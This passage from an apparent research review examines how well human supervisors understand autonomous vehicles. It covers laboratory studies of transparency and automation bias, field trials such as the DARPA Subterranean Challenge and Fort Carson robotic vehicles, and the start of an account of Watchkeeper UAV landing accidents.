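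Tatasciore and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they pooled six of their group's experiments. Across all six, high transparency improved *d′*, sped up correct decisions, lowered reported workload and raised trust, but it also strengthened the bias towards agreeing and did not improve the detection of wrong advice. The pooled analysis is more recent than the 2022 review and more precise about errors, but all six experiments come from one laboratory and use nearly the same task. Its results also conflict with those of the base-defence experiments, in which people did reject more bad plans. This may be because the experiments differed in how easily participants could check a reason against the map, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

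For a test team, missing a fault is usually worse than rejecting a good plan. A display that makes supervisors agree with the vehicle faster and more often would raise their average score on a day when the vehicle mostly works, but it might not help them during the few minutes when the vehicle fails.

### Letting people ask for the reasons

Tatasciore and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use the reasons more carefully if they had chosen to see them, so in part of the experiment participants could pick low or high transparency for each mission. High transparency added no time and did not clutter the screen. Participants chose it on 39% of missions, and 12 of the 73 never chose it.

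They did choose it more often for missions that they had rated as difficult, which was sensible. A higher penalty for a wrong decision made no difference, but the penalty was a smaller cash bonus, so this does not show how people would behave if a real boat might hit something. Being able to choose did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, and participants reported a higher workload.

A second experiment with 88 other students removed some features that might have hidden a benefit, such as a preview of each mission, and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. Participants asked for the extra information on 43% of missions, and having the choice again did not make them more accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues do not conclude that people asked too seldom, because participants asked mostly on hard missions, where anyone would make more mistakes. In an earlier experiment they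 mention, participants requested more information on 68% of trials. Still, a test team that makes supervisors press a button to see the vehicle's reasons should expect them not to press it much of the time.

*Explainable autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb, Hastie and colleagues, 2018) applies a version of the same idea to underwater vehicles, using an interface that answers, in ordinary language, remote operators' questions about why a vehicle behaved as it did. An online evaluation favoured explanations that listed several possible reasons and worded each one tersely. This suits submersibles, whose supervisors often cannot know which of several causes applies. A single confident reason would suggest more knowledge than the submersible's narrow communications link can convey.

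### When the explanation is false

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) instead displayed explanations automatically, arguing that a supervisor of several drones has no time to ask for them. Each explanation named an event, the drone's response and the reason for that response. For example, a supervisor would learn that a drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower to keep the ground visible to its camera.

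Seventy-eight lay viewers, recruited online, and seven people with experience of drones watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds. Each lay viewer watched one of five videos, while the experts watched all five. The videos showed four drones searching an area, and in some videos a drone explained something that had not happened. The viewers then answered questions about what they had seen.

In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Nearly nine in ten lay viewers knew what the drone was doing, but on average they correctly answered only 23% of the questions about the state of the mission. When a drone correctly detected mist, the average was 62.5%. Five of the seven experts also wrongly accepted that there was a person in the picture. These viewers understood what the vehicle was doing but misunderstood why, the distinction made earlier with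 the invented boat.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook evidence against it. Their experiment cannot quite establish this, because every video contained an explanation and there was no comparison with viewers who had to interpret the same mistake without one. Viewers might have believed there was a person on the ground merely because the drone was circling the spot. The experiment does show that displaying a reason beside the live video was not enough to make most viewers notice the error.

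The more novel finding is that less detail may help viewers follow two drones at once. In two of the videos, one drone found a real person at nearly the same time as another reported mist that wasn't there. With short explanations next to each drone on the map, 64% of lay viewers understood both drones' actions, against 48% with longer explanations that included changes of speed and altitude. If the five groups were about equal, each had around 16 members, so the difference is two or three people. But it fits other evidence in the study. Viewers complained most often that things happened too fast, and only about a fifth of those who saw two simultaneous events reported watching both drones' video.

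The interface gave a detailed explanation only when the drone had low confidence in its decision. This demands less of the supervisor's attention, but it works only if the drone is unsure when it is wrong. In the video with short explanations, the drone that reported the nonexistent mist had high confidence, so viewers got no detailed explanation of the event that most needed checking. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to uncertain decisions and to those that could jeopardise the mission. The second criterion seems safer during tests, when nobody yet knows how well the vehicle's confidence matches its accuracy.

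### Two ways to come to trust a vehicle

Supervisors can come to trust a vehicle because it has worked well so far or because they can see how it reaches its decisions. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues that separated these two sources of trust with a simulated swarm of drones. People whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more and rejected fewer of its recommendations overall, while those whose trust came from transparency rejected more of its bad recommendations.

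A supervisor who has watched forty faultless transits trusts the boat because it has been reliable. If the swarm result holds for single vehicles, a supervisor who had also seen the boat's reasoning during those transits would be more likely to object to a bad decision later.

The result is more favourable to transparency than the Australian pooled analysis, in which people with more information were no better at catching bad advice. Both findings can be true. In the Australian task, the Recommender was right 80% of the time and participants received feedback after every mission, so those who saw its reasons also learned that it was usually reliable. This may have outweighed what they learned from the reasons. Similarly, a supervisor who reads a vehicle's reasons all week on a test range also watches it succeed.

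### Watching a vehicle and deciding when to step in

The plan-approval experiments leave out a central part of a supervisor's job, which is noticing that something needs a judgement. On a range, nobody tells the supervisor that the vehicle has made a decision that must be judged within 24 seconds.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to this. In the experiment, 27 staff and doctoral students from two Australian research institutions supervised a tracked robot as it explored four simulated tunnel systems. The simulator used the software and operator interface that CSIRO, the national science agency, had used in an underground robotics contest. Participants saw a three-dimensional map with the robot's planned path, its camera images and its status. They could help the robot once in each tunnel system by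 setting a waypoint, which ended the run.

Everyone watched the same recording up to that moment. The experimenters had built in a point where the robot would fail, and they treated the right time to help as when it had been stuck there for ten seconds. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. The novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually because the robot had stopped, come close to a wall or retraced its path. More experienced people waited to see whether it would free itself. One said afterwards that with more patience they might have seen the robot return to the efficient route unaided.

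Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored. After an intervention, a test log alone is not enough to determine this. Help from experienced and intermediate participants increased the area covered. Help from novices made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and some of it reduced the area covered.

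In the third tunnel, the robot did better without help. It met no serious obstacle until close to the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed this. Many of the others had presumably already intervened, while the run was going well.

The novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for those in between, although only 19 people answered this question. A test director may therefore learn very little from asking new supervisors how sure they are.

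These differences between groups are probably less certain than reported, because the analysis treats 108 interventions as independent when each person made four. There were also only five experienced participants. Some early interventions may reflect caution rather than a misreading of the robot, since a novice may think that it will probably recover and still prefer not to wait. To tell caution from a false prediction, the experimenters would have had to ask participants what they expected the robot to do next.

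Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. In one drone video, a drone displayed a blinking symbol and requested manual control, and six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. But a vehicle can ask for help only when its software has detected the problem. In the third tunnel, the robot was carrying out a faulty plan without difficulty.

Two views of the same ground can also lead a supervisor to misjudge the situation. For *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people simulated video of a ground vehicle carrying supplies while a drone flew ahead to inspect the route. When the drone's information conflicted with the ground vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to take manual control, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. Such a conflict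 can arise even when both sensors work, because the drone passed the spot earlier and a truck may have moved since. Andersson and Othman therefore suggest displaying how old the drone's view is, a simple form of transparency that the SAT levels do not explicitly mention.

Neither the tunnel experiment nor the thesis compared displays with and without the vehicle's reasons. The best evidence on this comparison is in a small part of the review by van de Merwe and colleagues.

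### What the review found for each kind of task

The review began with 1,714 search results, and 17 experiments met its conditions. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted them by what the participants had to do, and the answer changes with the task:

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most, with no added workload; mixed effects on speed; too little evidence on situation awareness |
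| Supervise and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, with lower workload in several; no benefit in some |
| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern; hardly any measured performance |

Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one of them, people monitoring a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers looked at the display for longer at a time when it included the robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty. They also understood and predicted the situation better. The extra looking may have been worthwhile there, but a supervisor who looks at one display for longer has less time for the others.

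The supervision experiments are the most relevant to test ranges, but their results conflict. In two of them, participants monitored unmanned aircraft and flew them manually around hazards. A display of each aircraft's past, present and projected flight path improved participants' situation awareness and reduced their workload, and there was some evidence that they began avoiding hazards sooner. In another, participants watched a robot navigate a maze and corrected its errors. Longer text messages giving the robot's reasons increased their workload, apparently because there was more to read, and did not improve their awareness or performance.

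A line on the map may work better than a paragraph because the supervisor is already looking at the map. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators that support this explanation. In the first two, the operators' usual screens showed the automation's activity next to each component, in one case with spoken messages as well. The operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and displayed its activities on separate screens. The operators' awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations than without those screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the new displays drew attention away from the plant, or that people could not follow the plant and the agent at the same time.

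Extra information hurt the nuclear operators' performance, even though they were professionals with a full view of their plant. Test teams often assume that more information can only help and, as in the third experiment, put an engineering screen with the software's internal data beside the ordinary control station.

### How far the results carry over to a test range

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The results may still apply to experts, who do not always behave differently. Most of the drone experts, like the lay viewers, believed a person was there when no one was. But in the tunnel simulator, experience changed when and how well people helped. Expertise seems to matter more for knowing how long a vehicle takes to recover than for doubting a plausible explanation,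 but this is only a guess, because one study had five experts and the other had seven.

The task is a more serious problem than the students. A person who accepts or rejects a plan knows that a decision is due, has the alternatives side by side, and can be right without ever predicting a movement. Several studies avoid this weakness, but they have others:

| Study | Participants | Watched a moving vehicle? | Could step in? | Compared amounts of explanation? |
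|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Students | No | Chose a plan | Yes |
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Lay viewers and seven experts | Yes, on video | No | Yes, but only short against long |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five experienced people among 27 | Yes, in a simulator | Once per run | No |
| Andersson and Othman | 33 people, few with relevant experience | Yes, on video | Decided whether to take over | No |
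| Flight-path experiments in the review | No identified specialists | Yes, in a simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments | Licensed operators | No | Yes | Yes |

The criticism about the task does not apply to the flight-path experiments, and the one about students does not apply to the nuclear experiments. None of the studies in the table combines specialists, a moving vehicle, real control and a comparison of explanations. A car simulator experiment by Kunze and colleagues, which Eloy and colleagues describe, also involved a moving vehicle. A simulated heartbeat conveyed how certain the automated driving system was, and drivers who received this signal took over sooner before a collision. However, they sat in the simulated car, with a driver's view of the road and only one vehicle to think about.

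Practice is another difference, and the student experiments suggest why it matters. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who worked with high transparency in their first block of 50 missions did no better than students who began with low transparency. In the last block, students working with high transparency were more accurate and faster than those with low transparency. People apparently had to learn how to use the additional information, even though every participant had watched a lengthy training presentation and completed 20 practice missions. A paragraph of notes is therefore unlikely to be enough training. A test team may reject a good display if it judges it on the first day, and may never get the benefit if it changes the display every week.

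Test days are also busier than most laboratory sessions. The Australian students, for example, had one screen and no voice channel. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transparency did not offset the harm done by a second task or by severe time pressure.

Finally, the automation stayed essentially the same throughout these experiments. The Recommender was always wrong on one mission in five, and nobody changed the tunnel robot's software between runs. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about supervisors whose mental model was correct until the automation changed. It is reasonable to expect the vehicle's reasons to be most valuable then, because "minimum distance is 500 m" would show the supervisor directly that the rule had changed, but this expectation comes from the theory and not from any of the experiments described here.

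Eloy and colleagues also cite Miller's suggestion that the display should show busy people only what they can take in quickly, and leave richer explanations for a review afterwards. This would suit test teams better than most users of automation, because they already hold debriefs and have the logs available. A supervisor who learns in the debrief that the boat turned because of a wake can take a better mental model into the next run, although the explanation comes too late to help during the run in which it turned.

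## What field trials and live exercises show

Unlike most laboratory experiments, field trials give experienced people control of a moving vehicle, which can really get stuck, fall over or hit something. However, researchers on a range cannot decide in advance when the automation will be wrong, and they can carry out only a few runs. Their reports therefore contain much more about what vehicles and supervisors did than about whether the supervisors had understood the vehicles.

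### Search missions with and without a supervisor

The most careful comparison came from the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams of robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. A person at the base station had to report what each object was and its location to within five metres. CSIRO led one of the top teams, which ran the software that the tunnel simulator experiment later used.

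Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, first analysed four one-hour practice runs that this team had made in a cave. The supervisor steered robots directly for less than nine minutes in total. The team correctly reported 16 objects. The robots' own detectors found 14 of them, and the supervisor found the other two by inspecting the map. This made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed a supervisor at all.

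The team then ran 12 new missions at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. Each lasted 30 minutes, with 16 objects hidden on a course of tunnels, ramps, stairs and barriers. Three or four ground robots took part, some tracked and some four-legged. The two supervisors had each done about 100 earlier runs, and each completed three pairs of missions. In the first mission of a pair, the supervisor could redirect or steer the robots. In the second, he launched them and could then only confirm or reject the objects they reported. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot. The team completed all the missions within three days, partly to limit software changes, which removed a common reason for a supervisor's mental model to become outdated.

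| Total or average over six missions | With a supervisor | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Time to the first object | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Time from a robot's detection to the supervisor's review of it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

The supervisors helped on some courses but not all. In two of the six pairs of missions, the robots found the same number of objects with and without a supervisor, so the whole difference of nine came from the other four pairs. On the last course, the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without a supervisor than with one. On another, the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap, and the robots made little progress without help. A robot that misses a passage misses every object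 in it, so the 96 objects are much weaker evidence than 96 separate trials would be.

The safety figures don't show whether having a supervisor made the missions safer or less safe. Robinson and colleagues report a 34% reduction for the missions with a supervisor, but this is based on only five events, which were split three to two, the most even split possible.

The supervised mission always came first, so each supervisor had already searched the course when he watched the robots search it alone. This may partly explain why he reviewed their detections faster the second time, although he also had less to do. Knowing where the dead ends and narrow gaps were should also have made the robots easier to predict.

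### Why the supervisors stepped in

During the supervised missions, the robots spent about 70% of the time on tasks that the supervisor influenced, for example by marking part of the map as a priority. The supervisor steered a robot directly for only about two minutes per mission. In interviews after each mission, the supervisors said they mostly wanted to save time. They sent robots towards areas that seemed likely to contain objects, kept a second robot near one that might fail, and guided robots through gaps where they tended to get stuck.

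Few of these interventions imply a misreading. A supervisor can understand exactly what a robot is doing and still want it to hurry up. One said he had given a robot hints that it probably had not needed. Some reasons had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour at that moment. A supervisor who had struggled with faulty robots that day said he was in a worse mood than the day before and felt more inclined to intervene. Another gave "panic" as a reason for taking the controls when time was running out. A test team that counted every intervention as a failure of the automation would include these interventions too.

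Interventions can also do damage. One supervisor recalled an earlier cave run in which he and his colleagues lost confidence in the automation and took control, and the robots rolled over and broke. In one of the autonomous missions, a supervisor watched a four-legged robot walk into a patch of grass, where it later fell. He said he would have moved the robot but was not sure that would have prevented the fall. The experimenters could rerun a situation without the intervention in the tunnel simulator, but not in Brisbane.

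The safety observers probably changed the supervisors' behaviour too. One supervisor said that he paid little attention to the robots' safety because he knew that other people were watching them. This was sensible, but it means that the missions cannot show how well he would have noticed danger on his own. He also had little information. When a robot's motor failed, the supervisor received no alarm and found out only when he got round to checking that robot and saw that it had not moved.

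### Trust rose, but surprises continued

Both supervisors said they trusted the robots more after watching them work alone. One concluded that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

The same man had just misjudged the robots. He had thought that their chosen paths would leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. "I think I predicted incorrectly," he said. He had about 100 runs of experience and had searched the course himself shortly before. In another mission, a robot squeezed through a narrow gap and then did not continue. The supervisor, who believed he knew how the software worked, called this a little surprising and explained that the software had not generated a new task there.

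Robinson and colleagues conclude that the robots' behaviour was not always clear to the supervisors, even when the robots performed well. These two cases support that conclusion better than the remark the researchers quote for it, in which a supervisor says that the robots get stuck outdoors because they see huge frontiers (edges of the mapped area) and try to explore them. The supervisor explains the behaviour confidently and may be wrong, but only a comparison with the robots' internal data could show that, and the study reports none. The researchers recorded what the supervisors said aloud during the missions, before anyone knew how each would end, but left those recordings out of the analysis.

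The rise in trust seems to have been partly justified. One supervisor said that the automation had improved significantly over the previous six to twelve months, so trust based on the older versions would have been too low. Watching the new version work without help was a reasonable way to correct it. But the robots did especially well on the last course, which could easily lead a supervisor to expect too much of them on a harder one. After another autonomous mission on the same course, the second supervisor said that the robots were more capable than he had given them credit for, but that their reliability was "still not there". The study used no trust scale, so it cannot show how much either man's trust changed.

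One supervisor recommended that newcomers first watch the robots run autonomously, to learn to trust them. This would base their trust on the robots' past performance rather than on an understanding of why the robots act as they do. People with that kind of trust rejected fewer recommendations overall in the simulated swarm experiment by Hussein and colleagues. Newcomers would be better off if the runs they watched included some failures.

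### Soldiers who preferred manual control

The supervisors in Brisbane liked their robots and had worked with them for at least two years. The soldiers who tried out armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 had neither advantage.

Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied 12 soldiers from one platoon during a US Army experiment. Eight were operators and gunners of the robotic vehicles, which soldiers commanded from inside modified armoured vehicles. The other four crewed the armoured vehicles. All 12 trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles. Four robotic-vehicle crews later took part in live-fire gunnery, and trained evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify.

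The crews reached that mark in 23 of the 28 engagements listed. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 points out of 700. The fourth, which had the least experience, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

Yet the soldiers had little trust in the vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness 1.6 on average and their autonomous capability 1.4, while gunners rated them 3.5 and 2.0. In after-action reviews, soldiers mentioned safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues think the novelty of the equipment, and possibly a lack of transparency when something failed, added to the distrust. The autonomous driving mode also had a speed limit, for safety and other reasons.

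As a result, the soldiers did many tasks by hand. The gunnery scores therefore reflect how well the crews could drive and shoot with the equipment more than how well they could supervise it. Trials of immature vehicles often have this problem, because people who distrust the automation switch it off and the test team then learns little about how they would interpret it. It is also unclear whether the soldiers trusted the vehicles too little, because the study does not report how often the autonomous driving worked. For an early prototype with technical problems, a rating near the bottom of the scale may have been accurate.

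The gunners rated the autonomous driving as poor, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators had influenced them, which is plausible for two people who share a vehicle and talk all day. If everyone in a crew gives a test director the same answer, those answers may all reflect one person's experience.

The researchers also transcribed audio from inside the vehicles during four gunnery runs and used software to count words connected with perception, such as "look", "heard" and "saw". These made up about 6–8% of the words in a typical run and about 4% in the run with the lowest score, compared with an average of 2.7% in ordinary language. Brewer and colleagues think that such words could indicate how well a crew is functioning. Four runs are too few to establish this, and the causation may be reversed, since a crew that finds more targets has more to talk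 about. Word counts also don't show whether the speaker was right. The recordings would be more useful if each remark about the vehicle were checked against the vehicle's log for that second, but the study reports no such check.

### Planned events and actual events

A demonstration offers a rough substitute for such a check because its hosts have a script. When the NATO group that Draper and van Breda introduced met to watch a demonstration, the hosts could compare the planned event with the actual one, and visiting specialists could ask about any difference. This comparison can show that the vehicle departed from the plan, but the hosts would also need to know what the supervisor expected at that moment to tell whether the supervisor misread the vehicle's behaviour.

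The NATO group was told to concentrate on demonstrations rather than discuss research papers. Members stated in advance how closely they wanted to work together on planning, carrying out and analysing each one. Only one of the 15 became a fully joint effort, between the Netherlands and the United States. The others served national research programmes with different aims, from supervising swarms to locating sounds through a microphone on a vehicle, so their results cannot simply be combined. The group was also looking for successful ways to supervise vehicles, and the host countries chose work that they wanted to show. Demonstrations chosen this way are useful for spreading ideas about displays, but they are a poor guide to how often supervisors make mistakes.

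### Taking over a vessel in the middle of a manoeuvre

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), researchers in Norway, came closer to finding out what supervisors believed while a vehicle was acting. They tested a five-metre research vessel in a sheltered harbour, with five participants taking turns at a control station on shore. None had driven a vessel remotely before, and only two had any boating experience.

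Each participant imagined being the captain responsible for ten automated ferries. One ferry had encountered an object that its automation did not recognise, and the participant had to assess the situation, take over with a joystick and bring the ferry to the nearest dock. Participants did not know beforehand that the object was a diver's flag on a blue buoy, a sign that people may be in the water.

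The researchers raised the alert by hand. The vessel's software then sent a camera picture, with numbered paths drawn on it, to a vision-language model, an AI model that works with images and text. The model picked a path and wrote a short reason. This took around 30 seconds with the 2025 model used at sea. The researchers brought the participant to the station only after the vessel had begun to follow the path at one knot. Like Bainbridge's plant operators after an alarm, the participants had no recent history to draw on.

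All five took over safely, reached the dock without a collision and identified the problem to some extent. But several said they had not fully understood whether the automation was acting or only making a suggestion, what it was trying to achieve, or when it had tried to steer away from the flag. One of the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had also performed well despite a poor understanding of the automation. In this trial, the participants knew from the briefing that they were supposed to take over, so they did not have to interpret the vessel's behaviour to make the right decision.

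Five safe takeovers also do not show that takeovers are safe. If each attempt had a 45% chance of failing, five in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The trial can rule out little more than a system that nearly always fails.

The joystick may have added to the uncertainty about who was in control. Let *m* be the automation's command, *h* the person's command, and *a* a number that rises from 0 to 1 while the person takes over. The vessel receives

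*(1 − a)m + (0.5 + 0.5a)h*.

If the person and the automation push equally hard in opposite directions, the combined command favours the automation until *a* reaches one third. This could puzzle a supervisor who believed that the automation was only making a suggestion. Christensen and colleagues do not connect the formula with the participants' confusion, and the changeover may have been too short for anyone to notice. Still, a test team should know that "the operator took control" can describe a few moments in which the operator's and the automation's commands were both moving the vessel.

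Much of the missing information was already on the screens. The upper one showed the camera view, the alert and the model's reason. The lower one had a map showing the vessel's past and predicted path, and where and how long ago the software had detected the problem. Participants who watched the camera view often missed the map, and those who relied on the map saw less of what was happening on the water. Participants also found the text too long to read during a takeover. They mostly asked for the same information in the camera view, where they were already looking: the predicted path, a label on the hazard and a few words about what the vessel was doing. This fits the nuclear experiments, in which information helped when it appeared beside each component but not when it was on a separate screen. But all five participants saw the same layout, so the trial did not test whether the one they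 wanted would work better.

A reason shown in the right place may still mislead the supervisor. Before going to sea, the researchers tested several versions of the software on 40 harbour scenes. The models were better at describing a hazard and a sensible general response than at choosing a good path around it. The best version chose a path that people found acceptable in only 68% of the scenes. A supervisor who reads "divers, keep clear" and sees the flag may wrongly assume from the sound description that the manoeuvre is also sound.

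The participants who admitted that they did not know what the automation was doing had not misread it, but some of the others may have. The researchers could have checked, because the software produced a numbered action and a written reason, and the participants thought aloud while the screen was recorded. But the researchers used this material to improve the display, and reported themes from the interviews without scoring anyone's answers.

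### When the logs take too long to read

Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy, argue in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* that difficulty understanding the vehicle often holds up sea trials. In many trials, they write, the planner and controller are perfectly good, and operators spend their time working out what state the vehicle is in, why its behaviour has got worse, and whether to continue, change or end the mission.

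In one example, a submersible develops a series of small faults. A process that manages one of its instruments restarts, the acoustic link deteriorates, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed occasionally loses contact with the bottom. The team could cope with each of these alone, but together they cast doubt on the vehicle's navigation. Somebody then has to work out which fault came first and which others it caused, using messages that arrived late and from different sources.

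Celi and colleagues base this account on their experience as practitioners. They do not give the number of trials or any measured delays, and they are proposing a remedy, which gives them some reason to stress the problem. Their account is still credible because it follows from how little a submersible can transmit. It also shows that logs do not always settle a question as soon as the vehicle is back on deck. If an engineer needs an afternoon to find out why the submersible slowed down, the supervisor had no realistic chance of knowing at the time.

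As a remedy, Celi and colleagues propose a large language model that reads alarms and logs, writes a short history of events and ranks the possible faults. It would have no control over the vehicle. They admit that such models invent things and handle causes and timing poorly, which are what the supervisor needs to understand. This is dangerous because, as the drone videos showed, people tend to accept a plausible reason. A ranked list with links to the log entries behind each fault would be safer than a single fluent account. Celi and colleagues propose judging such tools by the time to a diagnosis, the supervisor's workload and the quality of the decision support. A test team should also measure how often the diagnosis is right.

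### Swarms and combat aircraft

Nobody can follow every vehicle in a swarm of hundreds. DARPA's OFFSET programme developed swarms of aircraft and ground vehicles for use in cities, and Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describes its goal of launching 250 vehicles from a small area. Vehicles this crowded get in each other's way, and Brown uses data from a field exercise to analyse how often they blocked one another and for how long. The analysis concerns the swarm's efficiency, but the same data could help researchers find cases where supervisors misread what a vehicle was doing. On a map, a vehicle stuck behind another may look just like one waiting its turn, and researchers could use the data to tell which it was.

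*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET project, in which a person used a touchscreen to show how a group of small rovers should spread out. The person then followed the rovers' progress through plots, a display of their positions and a direct view. Here the supervisor has to judge whether the group is taking the intended shape rather than why one rover turned, and could judge this correctly while being wrong about several individual rovers. Such errors may be acceptable unless one of those rovers drives towards a bystander.

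*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) follows one swarm system through exercises at five urban training ranges in four years. The exercises took place about every six months, and the paper credits the early ones with shaping the system's user interface. Using exercises to improve the system was right for the developers, but this makes it hard to say why a supervisor did better in a later exercise, because the display, the software, the number of vehicles and the supervisor's own experience had all changed.

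Swarm researchers often study how much one person can handle. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) is one example. Workload is worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to how well a supervisor understands the swarm, because a supervisor who has not noticed that a third of the swarm is stuck may feel relaxed.

The uncrewed combat aircraft that the US Air Force began flying in 2025 raise the same issue at much higher speed. An announcement that an aircraft flew its route and landed by itself does not show whether the people at the control station knew, ten seconds before each turn, that it was about to turn. A flight report could show this only if the team had recorded what those people expected as well as the aircraft's track.

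### What a few runs can establish

The trials differ most in what they recorded about the supervisors' beliefs:

| Trial | People and runs | Comparison | Evidence about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, Brisbane | 2 experts, 12 missions | Same courses with and without a supervisor | Interviews after each mission |
| Brewer and colleagues, Fort Carson | 12 soldiers, 4 crews in live fire | None between displays or levels of automation | Trust ratings, reviews, word counts from 4 runs |
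| Christensen and colleagues, Norway | 5 novices, 5 runs | None | Thinking aloud, interviews |

Only the Brisbane missions had anything like a control group, and the researchers used it to measure the robots' performance. None of the three studies compared people who saw the vehicle's reasons for its actions with people who did not. The Brisbane supervisors belonged to the team that had built the system, and the Norwegian researchers recruited participants from their own organisation. These participants may forgive a vehicle's odd behaviour more readily than a sailor or soldier who has to rely on it.

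Field trials are good at revealing causes of problems that nobody would have thought to include in an experiment. In Brisbane, one robot wandered into the staging area because someone had left the way open, and during the same mission it walked onto a parked robot. A supervisor submitted some of his reports late because he had been enjoying watching the robots "doing cool things". A laboratory study of attention would probably not have included that distraction, though it is an obvious one on a real test day.

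A single case can also disprove a general claim. The Brisbane interviews show that long experience with a system does not always prevent wrong predictions about it. Estimating how often such errors happen takes many more cases. A team may need almost 100 independent comparisons between a belief and a log to estimate the rate of misreading to within ten percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence. If the researchers had asked for one prediction every five minutes, the 12 missions would have yielded 72. But all of them would have come from the same two men, so they would have been better evidence about those two than about supervisors in general.

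## What accident investigations found

After a serious accident, investigators can spend months on a single flight, recovering data from the wreck, questioning the crew and asking the manufacturer how the software works. They can therefore compare the vehicle's records with its supervisors' actions more closely than researchers did in the field trials. The automatic landing software of Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance aircraft, was involved in three well-documented accidents between 2014 and 2018. The software can abandon a bad landing and take the aircraft round for another attempt. In two of the accidents the crew had switched that protection off beforehand, and in the third the pilot cut the engine while the aircraft was already climbing away.

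### An aircraft that lands by itself

Watchkeeper is 6.5 metres long and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Thales UK led its development, and the Israeli company Elbit Systems was responsible for the aircraft itself. Their joint venture, UAV Tactical Systems, builds it and has supplied crews for flights at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. The pilot and the payload operator, who works the cameras and radar, sit in a container on the ground with the captain behind them. The crew send commands, which the aircraft's computer carries out. Because they cannot move the control surfaces directly, they are supervisors, even though the Army calls them pilots.

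The panel that wrote the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) had to work out the landing sequence in detail. A normal landing goes like this:

| Stage | Where | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Connect point | Last waypoint of the route home | Lowers its flaps, slows from 65 to about 55 knots, switches on two laser altimeters and joins a 3-degree descent |
| Final approach point | At least 1,200 m before touchdown | Holds the descent path, and aborts if it strays outside set limits |
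| Under-run point | 500 to 2,000 m before touchdown | Uses the laser altimeters to correct its height |
| Semi-flare | 7 m above the runway | Halves the angle of descent and lines its nose up with the runway |
| Touchdown window | 1 m above the runway | Begins to test whether the wheels have touched |
| Ground contact | On the runway | Pushes its nose down to press the nosewheel onto the surface, then idles the engine |
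| Cable | Further along the runway | Catches a cable with its hook and stops, because it has no wheel brakes |

Twenty conditions can abort the landing automatically, such as an inaccurate GPS position or too much speed. If one of them arises between the connect point and the roll along the runway, the aircraft switches to its take-off mode and flies to a go-around point. The crew then sees the reason, and can either repeat the approach or override that condition on the next attempt. Twelve of the twenty conditions have an override of their own. (Two of these each did the other's job, a known fault that crews had to remember.)

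Master override suppresses all the automatic aborts. After the crew selects it, the aircraft continues towards the runway whatever its sensors detect, unless somebody presses the abort button.

### How the software registers a touchdown

Elbit's earlier aircraft, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on its landing gear that closed when the wheels took the aircraft's weight. Some of these switches had failed, and Watchkeeper had to operate from rough strips that could damage them, so Thales preferred to detect the landing in software. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nosewheel, but the landing software does not use it. The switch only stops the radar and the high-powered laser from operating on the ground.

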